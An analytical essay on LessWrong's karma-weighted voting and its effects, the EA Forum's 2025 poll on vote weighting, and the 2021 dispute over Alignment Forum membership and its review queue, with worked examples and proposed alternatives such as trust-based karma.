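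| How people vote | Post A (ten established users) | Post B (thirty newer users) |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote worth 1 point | 10 | 30 |
| All cast normal votes | 20 | 30 |
| Two established users cast strong votes, everyone else normal | 34 | 30 |
| Established users cast strong votes, newer users normal | 90 | 30 |
| All cast strong votes | 90 | 90 |
| Established users cast normal votes, newer users strong | 20 | 90 |

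With normal votes, the larger group still wins, but by a smaller margin than if all votes were equal. With strong votes, ten people can match thirty.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on who uses strong votes. If a share *s* of each group casts them, post A gets 20 + 70*s* points and post B gets 30 + 60*s*, so post A trails unless everyone uses strong votes, in which case the posts tie. But if only two members of the established group cast strong votes and everyone else votes normally, post A wins.

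Post A would lose if all forty users cast normal votes, but it can lead when turnout is low. If only four users, chosen at random, cast normal votes, post A leads whenever at least two of them come from the established group, which happens about 26% of the time. With equal votes, it would lead only 4% of the time and tie another 21%.

At the extreme, a single early reader can decide whether a post stays visible. An EA Forum user raised this concern in 2018, when the forum was about to adopt LessWrong's scale. Under the forum's plan at the time, a post with a negative score would leave the front page, and one at −5 would also disappear from the full list of posts. A newcomer's post starts at 1 point, so one strong downvote from a user with 5,000 karma would take it to −7.

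### The head start of early users

Early users have had more years to collect karma. Suppose one author joined in 2009 and another in 2024, and each earns 1,000 karma a year. In 2026 they have 17,000 and 2,000 karma, and strong votes of 9 and 6. By 2034 they have 25,000 and 10,000 karma, and strong votes of 10 and 9. The author who joined first stays 15,000 karma ahead, but the gap in vote strength shrinks from 3 points to 1 because each further point requires much more karma.

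Scores have also risen over time, which helps newer authors catch up. On the EA Forum, *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* found that the average karma of a month's posts had climbed steadily, though the rise seemed to have slowed towards the end. This is partly because more people vote, and partly because individual votes carry more weight as voters gain karma. One EA Forum post from 2014 had 70 points from 69 votes in 2019 and later reached 179 points from 125 votes, so the later votes added nearly 2 points each, compared with about 1 each for the earlier votes.

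Something similar seems to have happened on LessWrong. A user of the original site said that reaching 1,000 karma was getting easier as the site grew. After the relaunch, a developer attributed a rise in the site's karma mostly to inflation from the new voting system.

Rising scores help newcomers most in catching up with people who have stopped writing, because early users who keep writing also earn the higher scores. If the older author in the example stopped writing in 2026 with 17,000 karma, the newer one would need another 15 years to reach that total at 1,000 karma a year, but only seven and a half at 2,000.

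Old posts can also attract new votes. One EA Forum author's 2015 post stayed at around 10 points for most of the time it had been up, then rose to 59 over a couple of years, partly because people kept linking to it.

*Revisiting the karma system*, a 2022 EA Forum post, listed both the concentration of karma and its inflation as faults. Inflation makes it harder to compare the scores of recent and old posts, but it also partly offsets the concentration by making karma from the early years count for less.

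### Many modest comments or a few excellent posts

A prolific user may have joined late. The next example compares a user who writes a great many ordinary comments with one who writes a few very popular posts.

| Author | Output | Average points from other people's votes | Karma | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent commenter | 5,000 comments | 2 | 10,000 | 9 |
| Occasional essayist | 20 posts | 150 | 3,000 | 7 |

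At five comments a day, the commenter would reach this total in less than three years.

The formula that approximates LessWrong's scale between 100 and 50,000 karma shows how the site trades quantity against quality. If someone has written *n* items that earned an average of *q* points each, their karma is *n* × *q*, so

strong vote ≈ 3 × log₁₀(*n*) + 3 × log₁₀(*q*) − 3

Doubling either the number of items a user writes or their average points per item adds about 0.9 points to their strong vote. A user who writes ten times as many items as another, but earns a tenth as many points per item, has the same voting weight.

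A user of the original LessWrong reported earning most of their karma in long comment discussions, where a typical comment ended up between −1 and +2. Even when the post that started a discussion earned only 2 points, the user could gain almost 100 karma from the post and comments together.

One commenter on *Revisiting the karma system* favoured larger differences in vote strength but conceded that the forum rewarded quantity more than it should, and suggested taking average votes into account.

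Frequent commenters probably know the site better than someone who visits twice a year to publish an essay, which supports giving their votes somewhat more weight. But that familiarity doesn't explain why the commenter in the table should have a heavier vote than the essayist, whose work readers valued more.

### Who holds the karma

LessWrong publishes its users' karma totals. In May 2026, its top 50 users ranged from Yudkowsky, with 161,838 karma, to Evan Hubinger, with 15,875. The writer Gwern was second with 81,865, about half of Yudkowsky's total. The site had 183,988 accounts, so the top 50 made up about one in 3,700.

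Together, these 50 people held about 1.68 million karma. The top ten had 41% of that, and Yudkowsky alone had nearly 10%. Their vote strengths, calculated from the published thresholds, differ much less than their karma totals.

| Strong vote | Number of users |
|---|---|
| 13 points | 1 |
| 12 points | 1 |
| 11 points | 5 |
| 10 points | 19 |
| 9 points | 24 in the top 50, and others below it |

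Yudkowsky had ten times as much karma as the fiftieth user, but his strong vote was worth 13 points and the fiftieth user's was worth 9. If all 50 cast strong votes for the same post, they would add 486 points, as many as 486 newcomers could. They might never all vote together, though, because some of them often disagree in public and some may hardly vote at all.

Older figures cover the middle of the distribution. LessWrong marks Petrov Day on 26 September, the anniversary of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judging a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983. In 2022 the site put a button on its front page that would take the page down, and gradually lowered the karma a user needed to press it. Ruby (2022) reported in *Petrov Day Retrospective* that 290 users had at least 2,100 karma, 1,178 had at least 300, and 1,504 had at least 200.

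These figures count accounts, many of them dormant. According to Ruby, 1,644 users with accounts old enough to take part were logged in on the day itself, and 335 of them had at least 300 karma. This more established group therefore made up about 20% of those present.

This allows a rough estimate of how much weighting could add to that group's influence. If all 1,644 users had cast one normal vote each, the group's 335 members would have contributed between 20% and 34% of the total weight, depending on how many had the 1,000 karma needed for a 2-point vote. The range is wider for strong votes. If the established group's strong votes averaged 6 points and everyone else's averaged 2, the 335 would have contributed 43%.

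But some users vote more often than others, and LessWrong hasn't published what share of the total vote weight its top users cast. That share would be a better measure of entrenchment than karma totals.

### Whether slow growth keeps the advantage small

Defenders of the scale reply that vote strength grows too slowly to entrench anyone. The EA Forum's team made this case in 2018, after a critic asked what a maximum vote of 16 points would achieve that a maximum of 2 or 4 wouldn't. The critic worried that small imbalances would compound. Suppose people with one viewpoint held 50% of the top posters' voting weight, a second group 30% and a third 20%. The third group's posts would do worse, so its members would earn less karma and its share would shrink further.

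The team's reply relied on a simple model. Each extra point of vote strength takes roughly twice as much karma, so the reply assumed that each level has half as many users as the level below. The average strong vote is then

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … ≈ 2

It might be higher in practice, because people with heavy votes tend to be more active. If a user with a 16-point vote is 16 times as active as a new user, and so on down the scale, the average vote cast is worth about 3 points. The reply concluded that a few newer users who disagreed could easily swamp the effect. It also estimated that the forum's leading users, who then had about 5,000 karma, would need 30 to 50 times as much engagement to reach the maximum. (On the published thresholds, they would need 100 times as much karma.)

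The arithmetic is right, but an average of 3 doesn't show how concentrated voting power is. In the same model, one user in 16 has a strong vote of 5 or more. Because these users are more active, they would hold about 19% of the total vote if all votes counted equally. Weighting raises their share to about 40%. It is hard to call this effect negligible, since it roughly doubles their influence.

The worry that voting power compounds is weaker. Howard (2025) asked EA Forum users in *Poll* whether the strength of a vote should grow with karma. One participant gave the example of two factions, with 67 and 33 members, that upvote only their own side. If vote strength were proportional to karma, the larger faction's comments would earn about twice as much karma, its members' votes would become twice as strong, and its lead would grow to 4 times, then 8, then 16. The participant noted that this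 doesn't happen in practice because vote strength grows much more slowly than karma, but thought that some feedback remained.

LessWrong's approximate formula shows how much. Suppose everyone casts strong votes, and members of the smaller faction have 1,000 karma each, which gives them a strong vote of 6. Let *r* be the ratio between the two factions' scores, and suppose their members' karma comes to differ by the same ratio. The larger faction then has votes worth 6 + 3 × log₁₀(*r*) points and about twice as many voters, so

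*r* = 2 × (6 + 3 × log₁₀ *r*) / 6 = 2 + log₁₀ *r*

Solving this shows that weighting raises a 2 to 1 advantage to about 2.4 to 1, and then the feedback stops. If the smaller faction's members have 10,000 karma each, the ratio settles at about 2.2. The critic was right that an early imbalance reinforces itself, but on this scale it doesn't grow without limit.

*Revisiting the karma system* made a different objection in 2022, which the 2018 model doesn't answer. Its author had a strong vote of 5 points, almost 6, after publishing fewer than a dozen posts, and thought this was far too much compared with a beginner's. The post said that because comments get much less attention than posts, one or two strong votes can make a comment stand out or disappear. It added that the most active users are probably also the most committed to the community, and so more likely to already share its beliefs.

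A single strong downvote can push a comment with a handful of upvotes below zero, even though the average vote across the forum may well be worth only 2 or 3 points. This is a better objection than the one about compounding.

A defender of weighting replied in another EA Forum discussion that most votes are normal votes, and that a normal vote counts for at most twice as much as a newcomer's. If that is right, weighting has little effect on most comments, and established users get their extra influence mainly in the few threads where they use strong votes, which are often contentious.

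### What a first vote does to later ones

An early vote may also influence later voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) with a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. It ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left a control group alone. Because they did this regardless of the comments' content, any later difference between the groups had to come from the added vote.

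*Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, quotes the main result. The first person to see a comment with an added upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see a control comment. Later readers didn't correct the false upvote by downvoting more, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average.

Added downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary of the experiment, that some readers corrected the negative rating while others piled on, and these reactions cancelled out in the final scores. He also reports that added votes led more people to vote, but that this didn't explain the whole effect. At least some readers seem to have changed their opinion of the comment.

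On LessWrong, this would help authors whose work attracts quick support from established users. It might also help established authors directly, because their posts start with a strong self-vote. One EA Forum user remembered that the site had cast a strong vote for each author of a co-authored post, so the post began with 8 or 9 points and ranked well above other new posts.

The 25% figure may not apply to LessWrong. Every vote in the experiment had the same weight, so it didn't test whether a first vote of 10 points sways readers more than a first vote of 1. The researchers also detected the effect only in politics, business, and culture and society, and not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". LessWrong's technical posts may have more in common with IT than with politics.

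The two sites also present comments differently. *Meta* noted that the news site didn't sort comments by popularity, so the effect came from seeing the rating and not from a better position on the page. LessWrong's sorting could make an early upvote matter more. But many LessWrong users vote to bring a comment to the score they think it deserves, which could make an early upvote matter less.

Even if friendly early votes raised the score of everything an author wrote by 25%, the author's voting power wouldn't increase much. Their karma would grow 25% faster, which by LessWrong's approximate formula would add 3 × log₁₀(1.25), or about 0.3 points, to their strong vote. Early votes probably have far more effect on which posts people read in the short term than on long-term voting power.

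### The EA Forum's 2025 poll

Howard asked his question on the EA Forum in April 2025. That community has different interests from LessWrong's and a shorter history of weighted votes. Its users vote on a similar scale, but fewer of them are near the top. In an earlier list of the forum's leading users, the highest total was 16,729 karma, enough for a strong vote of 9.

The forum appears to have kept the scale since then. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) announced in June 2026 that the forum was moving to a new codebase, starting with the home page and post pages, with the rest to follow over 12 to 18 months. He mentioned no change to vote weights and said that any large, unannounced change was probably a mistake. This evidence is indirect, but he would probably have mentioned a deliberate change to everyone's voting power. The two sites no longer run on the same code, so future changes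 on LessWrong won't necessarily reach the EA Forum.

Poll participants placed themselves on a line between disagreement and agreement with the statement that vote power should scale with karma. Of the twelve who commented with their position shown as a percentage, nine agreed and three disagreed. Several who broadly agreed wanted smaller differences in vote power or a lower maximum. People who comment on a poll aren't a representative sample even of the EA Forum, so these numbers are very weak evidence of what LessWrong's users would prefer.

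Howard feared that people with popular views would earn more karma and use it to promote posts they agreed with, and that dissenters would stop writing after seeing their comments disappear. A moderator replied that he rarely saw strong downvotes suppress good, relevant material. He accepted that the system could go wrong if high-karma users defended an old orthodoxy that newer users wanted to leave behind, but he didn't think this had happened.

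Another defender argued that if weighted votes entrenched people, there should be more evidence of it after so many years, and that controversial posts still changed people's minds. A third thought that posts change a community by being persuasive and widely read. On this view, equal votes would help only if they would have given high scores to valuable posts that scored low, and he doubted there were many such posts. Checking this would require recounting old votes at equal weight and reading the posts that rose. The forum's team could do that, but outsiders can't because individual votes are private.

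One participant thought groupthink wasn't much of a danger as long as the users with the most karma held different views. He pointed out that Habryka, one of the sharpest critics of the organisation that runs the EA Forum, had the second-highest karma there. He also suggested checking whether the most upvoted posts match the opinions of the highest-karma users. Habryka's position shows that someone can criticise the institution and keep their influence. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, since he has been prominent in the community for many years.

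Bob Jacobs, who disagreed most strongly among the twelve, reported that during a dispute people also downvoted his older writing, which reduced his voting power. He argued that the system encourages this because each vote affects both a comment's score and the author's future influence. Another user replied that retaliatory downvoting breaks the forum's rules and administrators can investigate it. Jacobs answered that administrators look into individual votes only when they suspect abuse, so a person who downvotes opponents a little at a time will probably escape notice.

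He also expected any poll on the forum to favour the existing system, because people who dislike it tend to leave, as he largely had.

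## The dispute over restricted membership

LessWrong newcomers can earn more voting weight by writing things that other users like. But the Alignment Forum has no karma threshold for membership, and its administrators decide whom to invite. In 2021 a researcher who had tried to join published an account of how badly the attempt had gone, and the argument in the comments led the team to open the review queue.

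### Three applications and no reply

Peter Hase was a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside machine-learning models. In August 2020 he began a long review of interpretability research, and Owen Shen, a member of the Alignment Forum, joined him. Hase applied for Forum membership twice that year. He heard nothing after the first application, described his research in more detail in the second, and again heard nothing.

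In December, Shen contacted Ben Pace, a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it. Shen and Hase declined because Shen could publish it on the Alignment Forum himself. Hase applied a third time, explaining the collaboration, and again got no reply. Shen wrote once more in the week before publication. Hase learned only then, about six months after he first applied, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team invited them.

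The review came out in April 2021 with Hase's name on it, but the software didn't let him answer comments on the Alignment Forum. Shen handled the comments and corrections. A moderator had offered to promote any replies Hase wrote on LessWrong, so he could respond indirectly.

A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed anything. A moderator answered that the team wouldn't make Hase a member and that his posts would get as much attention on LessWrong anyway. The moderator didn't want to decide alone and promised to raise the matter with the team, but then said they would be too busy for a few weeks. About two weeks after that, Hase wrote *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page that collects his side of the discussion, confirms that Habryka was the moderator who answered him.

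Some of this was bad luck. Habryka said the team usually answered messages sent through the site's chat button within 24 hours, but Hase hadn't realised the button opened a chat, and Shen had switched it off years before. Shen's requests had reached Pace on Facebook Messenger, and Habryka thought Pace had treated them as a casual conversation between friends. Habryka called this mostly a failure of the team's process. Still, Hase had done the obvious thing and used the application form, and he got an answer only because his co-author knew a moderator.

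### Hase's four concerns

Hase argued that the forum had in effect been closed to the public for more than six months, and that its discussions suffered because some people who would have contributed couldn't. He had no objection to a high bar, but he complained that outsiders couldn't tell where it was, and he warned that a system so dependent on trust could look like an old boys' club.

He also worried about the field's reputation. He wrote that candidates for professorships at the time avoided mentioning long-term AI safety in their job talks because it would lose them an offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. He expected academics to take the field even less seriously if they discovered they couldn't post on its forum.

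Hase's other two concerns were about using LessWrong as the entry point to the Alignment Forum. He found it strange to send alignment researchers through a site about rationality, since the two communities aren't the same. He hadn't wanted his review to appear only there, because he thought most of his academic readers would see LessWrong as a place for discussing rationality. He also feared that the association might politicise AI safety, as had happened with climate change, because LessWrong gave prominent space to essays by Scott Alexander, who had become a controversial figure after coverage in the *New York Times*. He acknowledged that he might be too worried about this.

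### Habryka's reply

Habryka apologised and explained that he thought the restrictions provided almost all of the forum's value to the researchers who had refused to join an open one, because they could expect good posts and comments and felt more comfortable sending other people links to discussions there. He defended the high bar for membership on the grounds that members could promote content, and noted that everyone else could still take part through LessWrong.

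The team linked the Alignment Forum to LessWrong because it is hard to get people to check several sites regularly, and many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular participants, and Habryka believed this one would have failed too on its own.

Hase found that plausible, but asked whether the arrangement still made sense three years later. He suggested splitting the forum into one channel for members and another for new posters, so that members could find promising work without visiting LessWrong. Habryka was open to changing the relationship if he could hire a small team for the forum. Until then, he thought, sharing code, data and moderation with LessWrong saved too much work to give up. He accepted that the association carried some risk to the field's reputation. The team had discussed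 this risk more than almost any other when starting the forum, and had judged it worth taking.

Hase also proposed trial memberships. Habryka replied that trials would take a lot of moderators' time, and that people hate losing something they already have. He remembered being frustrated when internships ended without a job offer, even though the employers had told him that an offer was very unlikely. Hase saw the point, but said he suspected that a community unwilling to try people out either couldn't grow or didn't want to.

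They disagreed most directly about feedback. The team only had time to reject submissions without giving reasons, and Habryka expected that doing so would make authors feel angrier and more powerless than before. Hase pointed out that authors already got no reasons, so even the single sentence he proposed would give them less to be angry about. Hase's argument was stronger, and the team later adopted his suggestion.

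Another participant, who had helped design the forum, was blunter about its problems. The designers had settled for a high and unpredictable bar because it is hard to tell in advance who will make a good member. They had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, which this participant thought clearly wasn't working. The participant still feared a flood of poor comments if the forum opened up, and thought loosening the rules later would be much easier than tightening them. By the end of the discussion, they largely agreed with Hase that anyone should have a way to take part, but didn't know how to achieve it without a lot of extra work.

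### The moderators' blind spot

Habryka told Hase that the team had considered his case and decided he didn't yet meet the bar. He admitted that "we might have a particular blindspot around transparency work", meaning interpretability. People in that area could publish in ordinary computer science journals and had an established field of colleagues to talk to, so he, and probably the other moderators, didn't see much of their work. He had recently decided the work was more important than he had assumed, and said he might later feel silly about having turned Hase down.

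Publishing in established journals made good work less likely to reach the people deciding on Alignment Forum membership, although it usually counts in a researcher's favour. The forum's reading list for beginners has a similar gap. In September 2026 it still recommended the same four introductory series as in 2021, even though a reader had complained that it contained nothing on interpretability and a team member had agreed that it needed updating.

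Reviewers who know some subjects better than others can skew a forum without meaning to. Suppose researchers write 50 good posts on agent foundations and 50 equally good posts on interpretability, but reviewers recognise the quality of 80% of the agent-foundations posts and only 40% of the interpretability posts. They then promote 40 posts on agent foundations and 20 on interpretability to the Alignment Forum. If the team picks new members from people whose posts were promoted, agent-foundations researchers will outnumber interpretability researchers two to one among the candidates, and the new members will probably promote the kind of work they know.

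To correct this, the forum would need people who know the neglected subject to help judge it. Raising or lowering the overall bar wouldn't help. Habryka did say the team would probably ask others in the field about Hase's work before making a final decision. A preference for some subjects can be justified if they are more useful for alignment, but Habryka said he hadn't looked much into the research on transparency, which suggests that his initial judgement was at least partly due to unfamiliarity.

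There is a little evidence that the problem extends beyond one moderator. A commenter who went through the forum's list of users thought it represented one viewpoint on alignment much better than it represented the field. This is one reader's impression and is not based on a count.

### Four meanings of "closed"

Hase and Habryka were partly arguing about different things. Hase called the forum closed because an ordinary person had no working way to become a member, while Habryka was mostly defending the high standard for what appeared on it. One commenter, apparently Rohin Shah of DeepMind, suggested dropping the word "closed" and asking separately how publicly *readable* and how publicly *writable* the forum was.

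Even "writable" has several meanings. A person might be able to submit work but need approval to comment, or be free to submit work that has almost no chance of acceptance. The table separates these meanings and compares the forum with the academic settings mentioned in the discussion.

| | Alignment Forum, early 2021 | Journal or conference proceedings | Conversation at a conference |
|---|---|---|---|
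| Who can read or listen? | Anyone | Subscribers, or anyone if the papers are free | The people present |
| Who can submit work? | Members; others could post on LessWrong and ask for promotion | Anyone | Not applicable |
| Who can speak without approval? | Members, and other authors replying to comments on their own work | Usually nobody | Anyone attending |
| What does it take to be seen? | A member's own decision to post, or promotion by one member or administrator | Approval from referees and editors | Other people's willingness to listen |

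The forum compares very well on how much the public can read. Shah noted that computer science papers are often free too, but conversations between researchers usually leave no public record, and the forum publishes such conversations.

Submission to the forum was harder to compare with submission to a journal. Habryka argued that writing a LessWrong post, and perhaps messaging an administrator, took much less effort than submitting a paper to a journal. It does, but a journal tells people that they may submit and then sends them a decision. Shah hadn't known before reading the complaint that anyone was deliberately considering LessWrong posts for promotion. Hase said that getting one of his safety papers into an AI conference had been easier than getting his review onto the forum.

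Hase eventually explained that he cared most about being able to post and comment where a discussion was happening. Journals don't offer this to anyone, so the forum was no worse than journals by that standard. Conferences do offer it to people who attend. Habryka replied that, for someone outside academia, getting to a conference and making connections there is much harder than commenting on LessWrong. That is probably right, but Hase was already in academia, and he was the kind of researcher the forum might put off.

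Habryka also compared membership to a seat on a conference committee, which is at least as hard to get and awarded just as opaquely. The comparison works for the power to promote other people's work, but less well for commenting, because conferences let people ask questions after a talk without joining the committee.

Shah agreed with Habryka about how open the forum was, but doubted that academics would see it that way. He offered two arguments for Habryka's side: that the forum resembles conversations among researchers at a conference, which are usually private, and that conferences with anonymous review still exclude people who don't know the field's unwritten norms. He expected neither to persuade an outsider. The comparison with conversation also didn't fit Hase's own post, which was close to a publishable survey of the literature.

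The site's design made the outsider's impression worse. Steven Byrnes, who posted on the forum, noticed that visitors who weren't logged in saw a box inviting them to comment. Habryka confirmed that if a non-member typed a comment there and then logged in, the box and the text disappeared. He promised to fix this. A researcher who lost a comment that way wouldn't have learned that they could reply to the copy of the post on LessWrong.

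One participant couldn't see why anyone was confused, since the forum's only permanently pinned post explained the rules. Another, a member who had read many posts there, had never noticed it. This second participant argued that the site should display an explanation when people try to comment or sign up, because most people don't read manuals.

### What a clean feed costs

The AI Alignment Forum's team says it would rather leave out some good work (false negatives) than show weak work (false positives). In the forum's FAQ, the team promises researchers a feed they can trust, "even at the expense of some false negatives".

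Suppose 100 alignment posts appear on LessWrong in a month and 20 of them are good. The table uses invented numbers to compare a strict and a loose standard for promotion.

| | Strict standard | Loose standard |
|---|---|---|
| Good posts shown | 10 | 18 |
| Weak posts shown | 2 | 24 |
| Share of shown posts that are good | 83% | 43% |
| Good posts left out | 10 | 2 |

A researcher with time to read 12 posts a month gets 10 good ones under the strict standard. Under the loose standard, 18 of the 42 posts are good, so she gets about 5 if she picks at random (12 × 18/42 ≈ 5.1). The strict standard is much better for her, but it shuts out the people who wrote eight other good posts. If scores or summaries helped her choose from the longer list, the strict standard would help her less, and the case for excluding those people would be weaker.

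The team is also likely to hear more about bad posts it lets in than about good posts it keeps out, because members can't see what is missing from the forum. Hase complained publicly, but other people the team wrongly turned away may have gone elsewhere without complaining.

Authors and their supporters can be wrong about which work deserves more attention. In 2023 a LessWrong user listed several alignment posts that they thought readers had unfairly overlooked. Someone who had read one of them replied that it was bad and that its author didn't understand the basic arguments about AI risk. The first user accepted this and removed the post from the list.

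### Why rejected work stays on LessWrong

Habryka left rejected submissions up on LessWrong so that authors would get something back as early as possible and treat promotion as a bonus. In his interviews with users, those who saw promotion this way published sooner and got feedback before they had invested too much in a piece. He believed this also made them less resentful if nobody promoted it.

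Wrongful exclusion from the Alignment Forum does less harm than a journal's rejection, which leaves the paper unpublished until the author finds another outlet. An excluded post is still public on LessWrong, so the author can link to it. Many Forum members also read LessWrong, and one of them may find the post and promote it later.

But Habryka recognised that some researchers get very little out of posting on LessWrong, and he thought Hase was a good example. For these researchers, he said, the arrangement in early 2021 was worse than an ordinary submission system, because they had to do all the work of writing first, with less certainty about the outcome and less recourse afterwards. Another participant expected an academic new to the community to see commenting on LessWrong as low-status and unlike a real academic discussion.

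A user who listed overlooked posts in 2023 complained that decent work on AI often went unnoticed among the other posts on LessWrong. The user wanted something between LessWrong and the Alignment Forum that would accept rougher work than the Forum does.

LessWrong itself has since become more selective. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, from April 2023, the team announced heavier moderation, especially of newer users. It planned to stop showing new users' comments by default and to require a small amount of karma before anyone could vote. *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes the team's standard reasons for rejecting submissions, each with a longer explanation for the author.

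The AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* says that LessWrong will publish a submission whatever the administrators decide. But LessWrong's moderators review a new user's first post or comment. If someone's first contribution to either site goes through the Alignment Forum's queue, both rules seem to apply, and the team hasn't explained which takes precedence.

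In the EA Forum post *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, a newcomer describes failing to get past LessWrong's moderators. According to the post, the newcomer was told that a proposal for measuring alignment was too simple, and then that a longer version was too complex. A moderator then said they had a policy of not reading it closely enough to decide. The newcomer tried posting in an open discussion thread instead, and LessWrong banned the newcomer's account.

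This is only one side of the story, and the moderators may well have been right about the proposal. A reader on the EA Forum found the rejected version very hard to follow, and its author agreed that the structure could be better. Still, the author called this honest, genuine feedback, and it came from a stranger on a different site.

### Objections to visible status marks

The omega beside an Alignment Forum score shows every LessWrong reader which work is on the forum. When the beta opened in 2018, one LessWrong user said they hated having the site's status divisions made more explicit, and asked the team to "at least hide our lack of worth from us". The same user had no interest in joining technical discussions of AI and rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialist areas. The complaint was about the display, and hiding the omegas would have addressed much of it.

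The commenter who had gone through the list of users argued more broadly that badges, a special karma and an application process suggest two classes of user, with members as the officially approved experts. People can't easily ignore signals of status, the commenter said, so these features may change how they behave in ways the designers didn't intend. The commenter thought that the LessWrong team was drawn to solutions that looked good in theory, and that it tended to miss such effects.

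Neither critic showed that the marks had changed anyone's behaviour, but a newcomer could plausibly decide not to argue with a comment because it has an omega beside it. Removing the marks would have a drawback, because they let LessWrong readers see what people with standing on the Alignment Forum think of a post.

The marks can also misrepresent an author. One non-member whose LessWrong work sometimes appeared on the Alignment Forum found the selection haphazard and very different from what they would have chosen. They asked for a clearer explanation of how promotion worked or more control over it. If they could have neither, they wanted all their work removed from the forum, because visitors to their profile there might misjudge their alignment work.

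### What changed in August 2021

The review queue addressed several of the complaints by giving non-members a decision and a short reason for any rejection. The site also began explaining the process to non-members when they went to post, so they no longer had to find the FAQ first. Anyone could now submit work to the forum directly, so it was no longer "closed" to submissions, one of the four meanings of the term.

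The other restrictions stayed in place. Only members could post and comment freely, and the bar for joining was as high as before. The FAQ published that month says direct participation is limited to "deeply established researchers in the field" and that the membership won't grow quickly.

Hase had also asked the team to publish an acceptance rate or examples of track records that had been good enough, and it seems to have published neither. This may be partly because alignment researchers don't agree on what good work looks like. *Review AI Alignment posts*, an appeal on LessWrong for people to assess alignment research, reports that many in the field wanted more review. Its author had hesitated to set up anything official because a field without settled methods has trouble agreeing on standards. But the team could have given examples of successful applicants without a general standard,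 and these would have given people like Hase some idea of what to aim for.

LessWrong also remained the route into the Alignment Forum. The queue arguably tied the two sites closer together, because it directs non-members and their submissions to LessWrong. Habryka had mentioned this as a possible drawback when he proposed the queue.

Some of the people the change was meant to help may not have heard about it. A commenter on the FAQ recommended announcing it in the title. In 2023, the LessWrong user who wanted a middle ground between the two sites was still complaining that they weren't even allowed to post on the Alignment Forum. They may not have known about the queue, or they may have felt that waiting for approval amounted to not being allowed to post.

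### Criticism since 2023

The link between the sites came up again in the discussion of LessWrong's stricter moderation, where one commenter found it odd that everything on the Alignment Forum also appeared on LessWrong. If LessWrong started expecting contributors to know Yudkowsky's early essays, a researcher might have to read them before posting about interpretability on the Alignment Forum.

A member of the team replied that the Alignment Forum was never meant to be the central place for all discussion of alignment. When it opened, almost everyone in the field had read those essays. Now that the field was much larger, the team member rather wished that researchers had another forum, which would leave the LessWrong team freer to shape its own culture. They also preferred to read about interpretability from people who knew the essays or had learned the same things about probability, causality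 and the philosophy of science elsewhere.

They expected changes within months, and mentioned renaming the forum, closing it or starting a broader one. In 2026 the forum was still running under the same name and membership rules.

The reply makes the restrictions easier to defend in one way, because a forum that is one venue among several can reasonably cater to people with a shared background, and a researcher it turns away can go elsewhere. But the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ still includes the hope that the forum will be the foremost place to publish and discuss alignment research, and the field's archive and library. As it gets closer to that, wrongly excluding a researcher does more harm to both the researcher and the field.

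Researchers may soon have another option. *An Alignment Journal* announces a journal with philanthropic funding and an editorial board of respected alignment researchers. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is an adviser. The journal could give authors like Hase the formal decision they expect from an academic venue. But if its editors come mostly from the circles that already run the Alignment Forum, they may overlook some of the same work.

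No published figures show how often the forum wrongly excludes people. The team hasn't released acceptance rates for membership or for the review queue, or a count of members by employer. The FAQ names seven organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, and says members work at organisations like these or collaborate with people who do. The administrators could publish the number of submissions they receive and accept on each research topic without identifying any authors. If interpretability posts were accepted much less often than others, that would be a reason to have specialists re-examine the rejected ones.

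## Other ways to weight or limit votes

Users and developers have suggested several ways to change LessWrong's voting rules without giving everyone an equal vote. Of the six in the table, the site has fully adopted only the separate vote for agreement.

| Proposal | Fault it addresses | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Karma based on chains of trust | Votes from strangers and fake accounts count even if nobody trusts the voters | LessWrong's team experimented with it in 2017, and volunteers later tested a prototype elsewhere |
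| Cap on strong votes of about 5 points | Large votes dominate quiet threads and can reveal who cast them | No sign of a trial |
| Votes of adjustable size | Voters can choose only a small vote or a very large one | Only in the annual review, in a different form |
| Voting weight based on average reception | Writing a lot can earn as much weight as writing well | No sign of a trial |
| Scores that average votes | Scores depend on how many people saw an item | No sign of a trial |
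| Separate agreement vote | A single vote mixes quality with agreement | Yes, on comments since 2022 |

### How trust-based karma works

When Habryka was rebuilding LessWrong in 2017, a vote's weight was roughly the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma. He was experimenting with a replacement, later known as EigenKarma, in which a user's karma would depend on how much trusted users upvoted them.

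This definition is circular, because working out whom to trust requires already knowing whom to trust. Habryka took the solution from *Eigenmorality*, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains how PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, deals with the same problem. In PageRank, a page is important if important pages link to it. The calculation starts by giving every page some credit, then repeatedly passes each page's credit along its links until the amounts stop changing. The final amounts form an eigenvector, which gave EigenKarma its name.

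On a forum, upvotes take the place of links. A standard version of the calculation works like this:

1. The site chooses whose trust to start from.
2. Each user passes a fixed share of their trust to the people they have upvoted, divided in proportion to the number of upvotes.
3. The site returns the rest to the starting users, so trust weakens as it travels further from them.
4. The site repeats the last two steps until the totals stop changing.

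If *d* is the share that users pass on, a user's final trust is

trust = (1 − *d*) × starting trust + *d* × (sum of the shares of other users' trust that reach this user)

Suppose Ana has given Ben three upvotes and Cleo one, Ben has upvoted only Cleo, and Cleo has upvoted only Ana. There are 100 points of trust, *d* is ½, and all the trust starts with Ana. After one round, Ana has 50 points, Ben 37.5 and Cleo 12.5. After the second round, they have 56.25, 18.75 and 25. The table shows where the numbers settle, and what happens if the trust starts with someone else.

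| Whose trust starts the calculation | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 59 | 22 | 19 |
| Ben | 15 | 56 | 30 |
| Cleo | 30 | 11 | 59 |
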